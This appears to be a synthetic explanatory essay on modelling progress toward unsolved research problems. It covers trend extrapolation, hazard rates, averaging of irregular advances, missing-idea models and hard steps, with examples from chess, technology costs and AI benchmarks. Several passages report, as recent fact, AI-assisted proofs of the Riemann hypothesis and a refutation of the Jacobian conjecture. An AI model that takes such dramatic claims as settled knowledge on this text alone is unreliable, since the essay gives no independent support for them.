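# Modelling progress on hard research problems and forecasting when they will be solved

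## How progress on an unsolved problem is measured and turned into a date

Forecasting research progress means estimating when researchers will solve an unsolved problem, such as proving a conjecture, building a machine with a new ability, or making a technology affordable. Every forecast depends on a model of how progress happens, though forecasters often leave the model unstated, and a different model can move the date by decades.

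The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, shows why it is hard to turn progress into a date. It concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis is that all the ones that matter lie on a single vertical line. Mathematicians could not prove this for all of the zeros, so some tried to prove it for a share of them. Norman Levinson showed in 1974 that more than a third lie on the line. By 2020 the proved share had risen to 41.6%, and at that pace it would have taken more than three further centuries to reach 100%. Then in August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that one of its models had raised the share to 67.2% in a single step. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would not have been a proof, because the share is a limit taken over ever more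 zeros, and a limit of 100% allows exceptions if they are rare enough.

In October another AI company, OpenAI, announced a proof of a weaker statement, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to require new concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), but this one combined old ideas in a new way. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had worked out with an AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

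In August the solution was about three months away, but the best-known number for the problem, a proved share of 67.2%, did not indicate this. The share did not mean that two thirds of the work was done, because mathematicians did not know how much work remained or which partial results counted towards the solution. The solution was a single event, with no half-proved state beforehand from which to extrapolate.

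Forecasters have two main ways to estimate when a problem will be solved. They can choose a progress measure, a number that tracks how far work on the problem has come (a proved bound, a speed, a count of solved subproblems), and extend its trend to a target. Or they can look at how long similar problems stayed open, without considering the content of the problem itself. The trend method suits computer chess, but for an unproved conjecture with no useful partial results, a forecaster has little to go on except the record of other conjectures.

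### Extending a trend to a target

Statisticians compute Elo ratings for chess players and programs from the results of their games, and a higher rating means a better chance of winning (Our World in Data, 2026). In a chart in the roboticist Hans Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), the rating of the best chess machines rises from 800 in 1956, which he labels "infant", to over 2700 in 1997, which he labels "world champion". The average gain is about 46 points a year. A forecaster who assumes this rate will continue can use it to estimate when a program will reach a given rating. If the best program is rated 2000 and the human champion 2800, the program would close the 800-point gap in a little over 17 years.

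The chess writer David Levy made a forecast of this kind in 1986. He extrapolated the ratings that programs had achieved between 1967 and 1985 and predicted that a machine would reach world-champion strength in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. An error of three years is good for a forecast made eleven years ahead. This accuracy depended on a measure directly tied to the goal, because a program that gains rating points is by definition getting better at beating people.

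Even here the date depends on how the target is defined. Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match in 1997, but AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* notes that the top machine rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list did not pass the top human rating until 2006. The association tests programs on standard hardware, whereas Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine. A computer therefore beat the champion in a match nine years before a program on an ordinary computer had a higher rating than any human, although the two milestones sound nearly the same.

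The choice of measure matters as much. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives the example of the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Progress in ginning could be measured by cotton processed per minute in a laboratory, cotton per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injured workers. A new gin might change all of these, but there is no reason to expect it to change them by the same amount. A forecaster who extrapolates the laboratory figure therefore needs a further argument to predict the price of cotton.

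### What counts as a straight line

Data are easiest to extrapolate when they form a straight line, and whether they do depends on the scale of the axis. On a linear scale, equal distances represent equal additions, so 100 to 200 takes up as much room as 200 to 300. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 100 to 200 takes up as much room as 200 to 400. Steady exponential growth, such as a doubling every ten years, therefore curves upward on a linear scale but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one.

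The choice between a linear and a logarithmic scale has a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose a progress measure rose from 100 to 200 over the past ten years and the target is 1600. A straight line on a linear scale adds 10 a year and reaches the target in 140 years. A straight line on a logarithmic scale doubles the measure every decade and reaches it in 30. Two data points fit both lines perfectly. More data help, but a short or noisy series often leaves the matter open, and the forecaster has to choose. AI Impacts' researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and they lean towards exponential in ambiguous cases. That is a sensible rule for a large collection of trends, but in a single forecast it may largely determine the date.

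Some measures have a scale built in. Elo chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, counting a draw as half a point, and at 800 points the ratio is a hundred to one. A program that gains a steady 46 points a year is therefore improving its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. A chart of its rating would show a straight line, while a chart of the odds would curve steeply upward. A chart of its percentage score against that opponent would rise and then flatten out just below 100%. All three charts describe the same games, so "progress is steady" or "progress is slowing down" means little without a stated scale.

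### Hazard rates and survival curves

When a conjecture has no helpful progress measure, forecasters use the statistics of lifetimes. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that someone solves a problem, given that it is still open. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of problems still open t years after being posed.

When the hazard rate is constant, the curve has a simple form. If mathematicians solve a share h of the remaining problems every year, then (1 − h)^t of them are left after t years. Letting the solutions arrive continuously, instead of once at the end of each year, turns this into

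S(t) = e^(−ht)

At a rate h of 1% a year, 90% of problems are still open after ten years, 37% after a hundred and 5% after three hundred. The median wait is ln 2 / h, or 69 years. The mean wait is 1/h, or 100 years, which is longer because a minority of problems stay open for centuries. "The typical wait is 69 years" and "the average wait is 100 years" are therefore the same forecast. A 1% rate is realistic for famous conjectures. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not rule it out for a set of 144, and Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, fitted the same kind of curve to a similar list and found a median of 117 years.

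The formula is based on the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The wait for the next event follows exactly the survival curve above. Independent events cluster more than most people expect. If a field makes one advance a year on average, 37% of years bring none and 26% bring two or more, even though its underlying rate of progress stays the same.

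If the hazard rate is constant, the expected remaining wait for a solution does not shrink as a problem ages. Suppose a conjecture has been open for 200 years with a hazard rate h of 1% a year. The chance that it stays open for another t years is S(200 + t) / S(200). The 200 cancels out, leaving e^(−ht), the same as for a conjecture posed today, so the median remaining wait is still 69 years. Similarly, a die that has not shown a six in twenty throws is no more likely to show one on the next. Anyone who thinks an old problem is "due" must believe that its hazard rate has risen, for example because tools have improved or more people are working on it.

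In practice the forecaster doesn't know the rate either, so a long wait is a reason to forecast a later solution. If half the problems on a list have a hazard rate of 10% a year and the other half 0.1%, then after 30 years about 95% of those still open will be from the low-rate half. The average rate among the open problems will have dropped from about 5% to 0.6%, although no single problem has become harder. The same reasoning applies to one problem of unknown difficulty, since every year without a solution is some evidence that its rate is low.

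Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession says that after N trials, all of them failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + 2). Tom Davidson, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the report defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Treating each year since the field began in 1956 as a trial gives 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036.

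Davidson did not believe the 20% forecast. Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance of success on the first trial, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, points out that this would have required the founders of the field to give AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, a judgement based on how long other ambitious technologies and conjectures had taken, and the forecast for 2036 fell to 4%. It still depended heavily on the starting guess, ranging from 1% to 9% for first-year chances from 1 in 1000 to 1 in 100.

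### Calendar time and effort

All of these rates are per year, but progress depends on researchers, money and equipment, and the amount of each changes over time. Plotting progress against cumulative effort (all the researcher-years, money or computation used so far) therefore gives a different curve from plotting it against the calendar.

In chess, the curve of playing strength over time differs sharply from the curve of playing strength against computer speed. Moravec credits forty years of improvement to a handful of good ideas and stored openings and endings, but especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), a blog post, reports that experts once thought each doubling of a computer's speed added about 50 rating points, and that the estimate had since fallen to about 30. As long as speed doubles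 every two years, a fixed gain per doubling makes ratings rise in a straight line over time. Plotted against speed, the curve flattens, because each further 50 points takes twice the speed that the last 50 did. Extending the line over time into the future assumes that speed will keep doubling. Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of chess predictions and compared experts' guesses with two extrapolations, one from positions examined per second and the other from playing strength gained per year.

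Hazard rates change in the same way. Suppose each mathematician has a small, constant chance per year of proving a given conjecture, and the number of mathematicians grows by 2% a year. That is close to the growth rate of world population, which Hisano and Sornette use as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. A conjecture whose hazard rate starts at 1% a year then has a median wait of about 43 years, compared with 69 if the number of mathematicians stayed constant. If it is still unproved after thirty years, its hazard rate has risen to 1.8%, so the expected remaining wait is shorter than it was at the start, at least in years. Statisticians call this process non-stationary because its rates change over time.

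Davidson made the AGI forecast using three definitions of a trial. With each calendar year as a trial, the central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It was 8% when a trial was a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far, and 15% when a trial was a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Davidson expected both inputs to grow quickly, which puts more trials in the same sixteen years. None of the three definitions is obviously right. Effort seems closer to the cause of progress than the calendar is, but turning a forecast in researcher-years into a date also requires a forecast of how many researchers there will be. That second forecast can fail abruptly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that by August 2026 many mathematicians were describing a "phase transition" in what AI models could do in their field, a change that would not have shown up in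 a count of human mathematicians.

To get from a past rate to a date, a forecaster has to assume something about how the rate will behave from now on. Five views of this compete:

- Advances arrive irregularly, but there are enough of them that the average pace stays steady and a straight line is a fair forecast.
- A fixed number of ideas is missing, and the date depends on how many are left and how long each takes to find.
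- Progress comes from several factors that multiply one another's effects or hold one another back, so no single trend can be extended alone.
- Nobody knows the difficulty of an unsolved problem even to within a factor of ten, and a forecast should spread its probability over orders of magnitude of effort.
- Results get harder to find while the effort spent on finding them grows, and the pace depends on which of the two grows faster.

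## The view that irregular advances average out to a steady pace

Average progress can follow a nearly straight line even when single advances come at irregular times and differ greatly in size. Insurers rely on the same effect. They can't tell which houses will burn next year, but with enough policies they can predict the total cost of the fires quite well. A forecaster who takes this view largely ignores which idea comes next and extends the average pace.

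### How the averaging works

Suppose that advances arrive as a Poisson process at an average rate of λ per year, and that each one moves the progress measure by a random amount with mean μ. Over t years the expected number of advances is λt, so the expected progress is

λμt

This is a straight line with slope λμ, although nothing in the calculation makes the advances regular or equal.

Actual progress scatters around the line because both the number of advances and their sizes vary. In a Poisson process the variance of the number equals its mean, λt. If σ is the standard deviation of a single advance's size, the varying number contributes λtμ² to the variance of total progress and the varying sizes contribute λtσ². The square root of the sum, divided by the expected progress, is the relative error:

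√((1 + σ²/μ²) / λt)

If all advances were the same size, σ would be zero and the relative error would be 1/√(λt). Real advances vary, and a common assumption is that their sizes follow an exponential distribution, in which small advances are common and large ones steadily rarer. About 37% of advances are then larger than the mean and 5% are more than three times the mean. In this distribution σ equals μ, which gives

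√(2/λt)

The relative error is 50% after 8 expected advances, 20% after 50 and 10% after 200. Halving it takes four times as many advances. A field that makes two advances a year takes a century to reach 200, while a field that makes fifty small ones a year takes four years.

The same arithmetic gives the uncertainty of a forecast date. If a target is 50 average advances away and researchers make five a year, they should reach it in about ten years, with a standard deviation of about two years. Over longer periods the chart looks straighter because total progress grows faster than the typical gap between actual progress and the line, but the gap still grows. It is equal to 4 average advances after 8 expected advances, and 20 after 200.

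### When the averaging fails

Some problems see too few advances for the irregularities to average out. The Hutter Prize rewards programs that compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey of public records of discovery from August 2026, notes that the prize's leaderboard had shown no new record since October 2023. That gap of almost three years is weak evidence of a slowdown, because if new records came every two years on average, more than a fifth of the waits would last three years or longer. Partial results on a conjecture can be just as scarce. The single jump in August 2026 in the share of zeros proved to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis was larger than half a century of earlier gains combined.

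Even a large number of advances won't average out to a steady pace if their sizes have no finite mean. This can happen when sizes follow a power law, in which the chance that an advance exceeds a size x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α makes very large advances more likely, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less. The average size of the advances so far then keeps rising as the record gets longer, because ever larger ones turn up.

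*Global fluctuations in physical systems* (2008) gives a simple argument for how the total grows with the number of advances, N. The largest advance will be roughly the size that one advance in N exceeds, and under a power law this size grows as N^(1/α). If α is 2, the largest advance grows as √N while the total grows as N, so the largest soon becomes a small share of the total. If α is 2/3, the largest grows as N^1.5, and the total grows at the same rate because the largest advances make up so much of it. Doubling the number of advances then typically multiplies total progress by 2.8. A forecaster who measured the average rate of progress over ten years and again over twenty would tend to get a higher figure the second time, even though nothing about the field had changed.

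Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, cites a 1980 proof by O'Brien that the largest term's share of the total shrinks to zero as terms are added if and only if the mean is finite. Bingham and Teugels showed in 1981 that, for a tail exponent α between 0 and 1, the ratio of the total to its largest term averages 1/(1 − α) in the long run. If the exponent is 2/3, total progress is on average only three times the largest advance, even after a great many advances.

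Some data on the value of innovations fall in this range. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) reports that the returns on new drugs fit a power law with an exponent of about 2/3. But for a sample of about 800 high-value patents, a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fitted much better. For lack of good data on research, Sornette and Zajdenweber's *Economic returns of research* used film revenues instead, on the grounds that both businesses depend on talent, investment and luck. The top film of 1993, *Jurassic Park*, earned almost forty times as much as the film in hundredth place, and the exponent over several years was about 1.5. At that value the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so a stable slope exists but the formula √(2/λt) no longer applies. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many advances, rather than four times as many. Film revenues are weak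 evidence about science. The drug figures are more relevant, but they measure money earned, and a drug that earns a hundred times as much as another need not be a hundred times as large an advance in pharmacology.

Averaging also assumes that the rates stay the same, and they may not. One well-documented case is the search for faster ways to multiply two n × n tables of numbers. For large n the number of operations grows roughly as n^ω, and researchers try to prove lower values of the exponent ω. It cannot go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives the record as 2.8074 in 1969 and 2.3755 in 1990, an average fall of about 0.02 a year. A straight line through those two values reaches 2 in about 2008. In 2024 the record was still 2.3713, and the six improvements after 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024. Even a steady pace may depend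 on effort that grows every year, in which case progress would slow when that growth stopped.

Finally, the advances have to add up on the chosen measure, but many advances multiply instead. If each new method makes a program 10% faster, seven of them make it almost twice as fast and fourteen almost four times as fast. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a steady supply of such methods gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

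Taking logarithms can also remove a heavy tail. Suppose that each advance multiplies performance by a factor of at least 1, and that these factors follow a power law. Their logarithms then have an exponential distribution, whatever the exponent, and the error formula √(2/λt) applies again. However, an error in the logarithm multiplies or divides the forecast improvement by a factor. If the forecast is a hundredfold improvement, a 10% error in the logarithm gives a range from 63-fold to 158-fold. A 50% error, which is what the formula gives for 8 expected advances, widens the range to between 10-fold and 1000-fold.

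### The record of 53 technologies

The most thorough test of straight-line forecasts is by Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They studied the unit costs of products such as transistors, solar modules, beer and industrial chemicals. They started from a general version of Moore's law, in which each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate. These rates vary widely. After inflation, the cost of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while coal still cost about as much as it had in 1890.

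Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate because each year starts from where the last one ended, so a technology that falls behind its past trend is not expected to return to it. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and extends the average past slope. The usual alternative is to fit a line through all the data and treat departures from it as temporary, so that a technology that falls behind is expected to return to the line.

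If m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the slope, and τ is the number of years ahead, then the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the slope, an error that adds up every year. With five past changes, the typical error is 1.1 times the size of a yearly shock for a forecast one year ahead and 10 times for a forecast twenty years ahead, where misjudging the slope accounts for four fifths of the squared error. With sixteen past changes, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7 yearly shocks. If a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, its expected squared error is twice what it would be if the true rate were known. The Poisson model above leads to the same formula, because its progress in different years is also independent.

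To test this, Farmer and Lafond placed themselves at past dates, forecast later costs from the five previous yearly changes and compared the results with what happened. They made 6,391 such forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large. They attributed this to good years tending to follow good years and bad years tending to follow bad ones, so that shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. Adding one parameter for this effect made the model fit the data. They chose its value to match the errors, so the agreement in overall size is to be expected, but a single parameter could easily have failed to fit all twenty horizons. They found little sign of heavy tails. Using more past data reduced the errors about as much as it should if the underlying rates were constant.

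This is good evidence that averaging works for the costs of technologies that are improving, but weaker evidence about research problems. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Progress also tended to be somewhat slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about eleven years ahead. And every technology in the sample already worked when its record began, so the data show how fast a working product gets cheaper but not how long inventors take to make it work.

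Even for solar modules, with 33 yearly changes to learn from, the forecast is wide. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the past decline of about 10% a year implies a median of about 15 cents in 2030. The 95% range runs from about 2 cents to about $1.20, and Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. Basing forecasts on cumulative production instead of calendar time doesn't help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods, and in the vast majority of cases they missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

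### Straight lines in AI

Joel Becker, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, defends this view of AI progress. His *Straight lines on graphs* (2026) describes the intuition that AI progress is fast but also "remarkably regular over time". Becker doubts that argument can convince anyone of this. In his experience, people start out suspicious, make their own forecasts, and change their minds only after straight-line extrapolations have repeatedly been more accurate. He presents the essay as an illustration of the intuition rather than strong evidence for it.

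AI models are far better at some kinds of task than others, but Becker starts from the assumption that these abilities improve at similar rates. METR measures ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. His colleagues found that time horizons grew at very similar rates across different kinds of task, including operating a computer by sight, where models were much weaker. He expects writing quality and research taste to improve at a similar pace, with time horizons doubling every three to seven months, though he says he does not literally believe all the rates are equal.

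METR's time horizons seemed to rise faster from about 2024, which anyone who expects a steady pace has to account for. Many people attribute the change to new training methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic scoring of its attempts. Becker is sceptical, and suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the tasks companies train on, so that the measured gains are real but cover a narrowing range of work. The harder tasks may also favour AI, because on some of them a model can check its score an unlimited number of times. The apparent acceleration may also be due to chance, since there were only about twenty effective data points.

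The averaging formula roughly supports Becker's view that luck could explain the bend. If the twenty points were independent advances with exponentially distributed sizes, the pace measured over each group of ten would have a relative error of 45%. An apparent doubling of the pace from the first ten to the second would then be about one standard deviation, which is not unusual. The real points may be more regular than that, which would make the bend harder to attribute to luck. Becker also says that luck becomes a less plausible explanation as data accumulate.

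Becker also accepts that the trends may not hold. He, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin built a model in which slower growth in computing power substantially delays AI milestones. He now thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will reach remarkable milestones before any such slowdown has much effect.

### Stockfish

Most records of progress combine the effects of better ideas and faster machines. The testing record of the free chess program Stockfish comes close to separating them. According to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an outside tester plays every development version against the same old version 20,000 times, on one machine and with the same thinking time. By this measure, Stockfish gained about 675 Elo points from 2013 to 2026, or around 50 a year, all of it from software. The survey found no sign of acceleration.

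The individual steps were uneven. The Stockfish team put version 7 about 60 Elo points ahead of version 6, but version 15 only 36 points ahead of version 14. Version 16.1 gained up to 27 points, and version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44. The largest step was version 12 in 2020. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, attributes it mainly to a small neural network for judging positions. Large steps like this one come among hundreds of smaller code changes, and Elo is already a logarithmic scale, so this is about as favourable a case for averaging as there is.

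Even so, the average hides a burst. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the released versions on one ordinary processor at three speeds of play. Its ratings imply these average gains:

| Thinking time per game | Nov 2016 to Jan 2020 | Jan 2020 to Oct 2021 | Oct 2021 to Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 39 Elo a year | 163 | 25 |
| 1 minute | 32 | 110 | 11 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds | 41 | 93 | 14 |

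Each player also gets a little extra time per move. In the fastest games, more than half of the gain over nine years came in the 21 months after January 2020, when the neural network arrived and the team improved it. A forecaster who extended the earlier pace from January 2020 would have predicted a gain of about 235 points over the next six years, but the actual gain was 395. A forecaster who extended the pace of those 21 months from October 2021 would have predicted a gain of almost 700 points by January 2026, but the actual gain was 105.

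Part of the later flattening may come from how progress is measured. Very strong programs draw most of their slower games, and draws compress differences in rating, which would help explain why recent gains look smaller in those games. The inputs to development also changed, even though the test machine stayed the same. Volunteers supply computing time for testing changes, and the team trains its networks on hundreds of billions of positions. Stockfish therefore supports the averaging view over thirteen years, but over four or five years one new idea could make the average badly misleading.

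### Where the solution lies on the line

A straight-line trend shows how fast a field is progressing, but forecasting when a problem will be solved also requires knowing how much more progress is needed. In computer chess, the human champion's rating marked the level programs had to reach. For most hard problems, nobody knows where on the scale the solution lies. Forecasters can use METR's trend to estimate when models will complete tasks that take a person a month, but it doesn't show what length of task corresponds to doing all the work of a scientist.

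One way around this is to ask experts how far their field has come. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson asked researchers who had spent twenty years in a field of AI what share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability it had covered in that time. Hanson, a former AI researcher, guessed 5–10% for work on probability, with no noticeable acceleration, and the colleagues he asked at a conference roughly agreed. He concluded that at that pace human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

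He kept adding answers until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Claire Cardie 20% for processing human language, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that his field, constraint satisfaction, which looks for solutions that meet a set of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later extrapolated from all the usable answers, which came from about fifteen experts. It divided the twenty years by the share of progress covered to get the total time, then subtracted the time already spent. The median estimate for reaching human level was 372 years from 2020.

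This method has failed badly for language. Cardie's 20% implied human-level ability in 2093, and Henry Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implied 2196. By 2026 language models were translating, summarising and answering questions at least as well as most people. They had also gone well beyond the abilities Hanson asked his respondents about. That year, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is a well-known problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. Progress in robotic grasping is harder to measure, but an estimate of two thousand years or more seems no more reliable.

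Hanson had made the forecast conditional on "current rates of progress", and the rates changed. Some of his respondents had already noticed this, including Kautz, who reported a clear acceleration over the previous five years. The percentages were also a poor measure to extend in a straight line. Someone who invests $1,000 at 10% a year and wants a million has about $6,700 after twenty years, which is 0.6% of the way. Hanson's method would put the total wait at about 3,500 years, when it is actually 72.

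AI had been growing in this way, at least in its inputs. The price of computation fell roughly tenfold every eight years over the decades before the survey. If "current rates" includes that trend, 372 more years would make computation about 10^46 times cheaper, which is far beyond any physical limit. If it doesn't, the forecast is for a world in which computers stop improving, and the researchers' experience of the previous twenty years is weak evidence about such a world.

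The answers also varied widely with the respondents' experience. In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, and the same calculation on 107 usable responses gave a median of 36 years from 2020. The median was 24 years for those with less than ten years in their field and 142 years for the eight with at least twenty. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so that a long career averages in more of the slow years. Two thirds of the respondents said that progress was accelerating, so most of them rejected the assumption behind the calculation.

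## The view that a fixed number of ideas is missing

Researchers often say that a problem is still open because it needs two or three new ideas. This amounts to a forecasting model in which they solve the problem when they find the last missing idea, so the date depends on how many ideas are missing and how quickly researchers find them. Only those ideas count as progress in this model, whereas a straight-line trend includes every advance.

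### The waiting time for k ideas

Suppose that a problem needs k more ideas and that each researcher finds them at an average rate of λ per year. If N researchers work independently, they find Nλ ideas a year between them. The wait for each idea then follows the same exponential curve as the wait for an event in a Poisson process, with a mean of 1/(Nλ) years. The total wait is the sum of k such waits, and statisticians call its distribution the Erlang distribution. Its mean is

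k/(Nλ)

The variances of independent waits also add up, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of k:

√k/(Nλ)

For example, suppose five ideas are missing and each of 20 researchers finds one per century on average. Together they find one every five years, so the expected wait for all five is 25 years, with a standard deviation of 11.

If only one idea is missing, the model has the constant hazard rate described earlier, under which an old problem is no closer to a solution than a new one. If several are missing, the expected remaining wait falls as the problem ages. The five-idea problem has a 44% chance of still being open after 25 years. If it is, the expected remaining wait has dropped from 25 years to 10, because researchers have probably found most of the ideas by then. A forecaster who knows that k is five can therefore reasonably call the problem "due".

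### Adding researchers to a long shot

The chance of success by a deadline t years away is the chance that a Poisson process with Nλt expected events produces at least k of them. For the five-idea problem and a deadline of ten years, this gives:

| Researchers | Expected ideas in ten years | Chance of finding all five | Effect of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.02% | |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4% | × 21 |
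| 20 | 2 | 5% | × 14 |
| 40 | 4 | 37% | × 7 |
| 80 | 8 | 90% | × 2.4 |
| 160 | 16 | 99.96% | × 1.1 |

When Nλt is far below 1, the chance of success is roughly (Nλt)^k / k!. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies that chance by almost 2^k, or 32 for five ideas, because all five must arrive before the deadline and each becomes about twice as likely to. Once success is nearly certain, more researchers add almost nothing. Extra time has the same effect as extra people, since only the product Nλt matters. Forty researchers have the same chance of success in ten years as twenty researchers have in twenty years.

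Under this model, concentrating effort is therefore better. Within ten years, eighty researchers divided equally among four such problems would solve 0.2 of them on average, but if they all worked on one, they would have a 90% chance of solving it. In practice the gain would be smaller, because large groups duplicate work and spend time on coordination. Going from five researchers to ten on a single problem makes success 21 times as likely, but the chance is still below 1%.

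### Ideas in order, in any order, and alternatives

So far it makes no difference whether the ideas have to come in a fixed order, because all 20 researchers can work on whichever ones remain. Often they can't. Suppose that only four people can usefully work on any one idea, so that each idea takes them 25 years on average. The expected wait for the whole problem then depends heavily on how the ideas are related:

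- If each idea builds on the one before, four researchers work while sixteen wait, and the solution takes 125 years.
- If the ideas can come in any order, five teams work side by side and the slowest sets the date. The expected wait is 25 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 57 years.
- If the ideas are alternatives and any one of them is enough, the teams' rates add up and the wait is 5 years.

The number of people and the difficulty of each idea are the same each time. Real problems mix these patterns. If researchers need either of two other ideas before they can find a third, they find it after 37.5 years on average. If they need both, the average is 62.5 years. For more complicated networks of ideas, the formulas soon become unmanageable, but a forecaster can still simulate the network many times.

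### Hard steps

The top row of the table shows how studying only successful teams can mislead. A team of five researchers that finds one idea every 20 years on average has about one chance in 5,800 of finding all five ideas within ten years. When a team does succeed, the gaps between ideas average only about 1.7 years, because all five have to fit within the ten years. Anyone who studied only those teams would conclude that such ideas take less than two years each, rather than 20.

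The physicist Brandon Carter applied this kind of reasoning to evolution in 1983. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, which is the same order of magnitude as the Sun's lifetime of about ten billion years, although unrelated processes govern the two. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, people should have found themselves on a much younger Earth. An expected time close to the Sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that the expected time is far longer than the Sun's lifetime. On most planets, the star would burn out before intelligence evolved. Observers exist only where evolution was lucky, and even there it probably took much of the time available. In Carter's model, evolution has to pass a series of "hard steps", each with an expected time longer than the planet has available.

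*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), an essay on why the universe shows no sign of advanced civilisations, illustrates the result with five locks. Someone has an hour to open them one after another by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the very rare cases where all five open in time, the two easiest locks take about their expected times and the middle one averages 0.20 hours. The two hardest average 0.24 hours each, although one has ten times the expected time of the other, and the time left over also averages 0.24 hours.

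This happens because a hard lock is about equally likely to open at any moment of the hour. If a lock has an expected time of 100 hours, the chance of opening it in a given minute is 1 in 6,000, and it is hardly lower in the last minute than in the first. In successful attempts, all ways of dividing the hour among the hard locks and the time left over are therefore about equally likely. The difficulty of a lock affects how often attempts succeed, but not how the time is divided when they do. With n hard locks, the time is divided into n + 1 parts, each averaging 1/(n + 1) of the total. *Five Locks*, a web page about a similar puzzle with a limit of half an hour, reports 162,767 successes in 200 million simulated attempts. In the successful attempts, the last two locks took 457 and 460 seconds on average.

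The even spacing of past steps is therefore little guide to how hard the next one is. Someone who has opened the first four of Hanson's locks within the hour will typically have spent about 20 minutes on the fourth, though its expected time was ten hours. The fifth, not yet started, will still take 100 hours on average, because luck with the earlier locks doesn't make it easier to open.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) make the same point statistically in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They calculated how well different expected times for the steps explain the dates in the fossil record, given that people could only observe a planet where every step had succeeded. As the expected times grow towards infinity, the likelihood of the observed dates levels off above zero, so the dates can never rule out even extremely difficult steps.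 They concluded that the expected times probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, but their log-uniform prior already allowed for enormous times.

How much this applies to research depends on how the forecaster chose the example. In evolution the selection is unavoidable, because planets where intelligent life failed to evolve have no observers. A historian of science can, at least in principle, see the failures by looking at all the problems that seemed equally promising at some date, not just those that went well. If most of them progressed at a similar pace, that pace is informative. A forecaster who picks a field because of its string of breakthroughs reintroduces the bias, much as Farmer and Lafond did when they dropped technologies that had not improved.

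### Were the steps in evolution hard?

Even the number of steps in evolution is uncertain. Carter first suggested one or two, assuming that life on Earth had billions of years left. Later climate models put the remaining time at roughly one billion years. If there are n steps, the time left should be about 1/(n + 1) of the total, so less remaining time implies more steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list later estimates of four and of five to six, and a calculation in which even twelve steps are compatible with the evidence. Hanson arrived at seven to nine in 1998 by estimating when each step happened. According to *Great filter*, a LessWrong article, a later simulation of his suggested four to seven.

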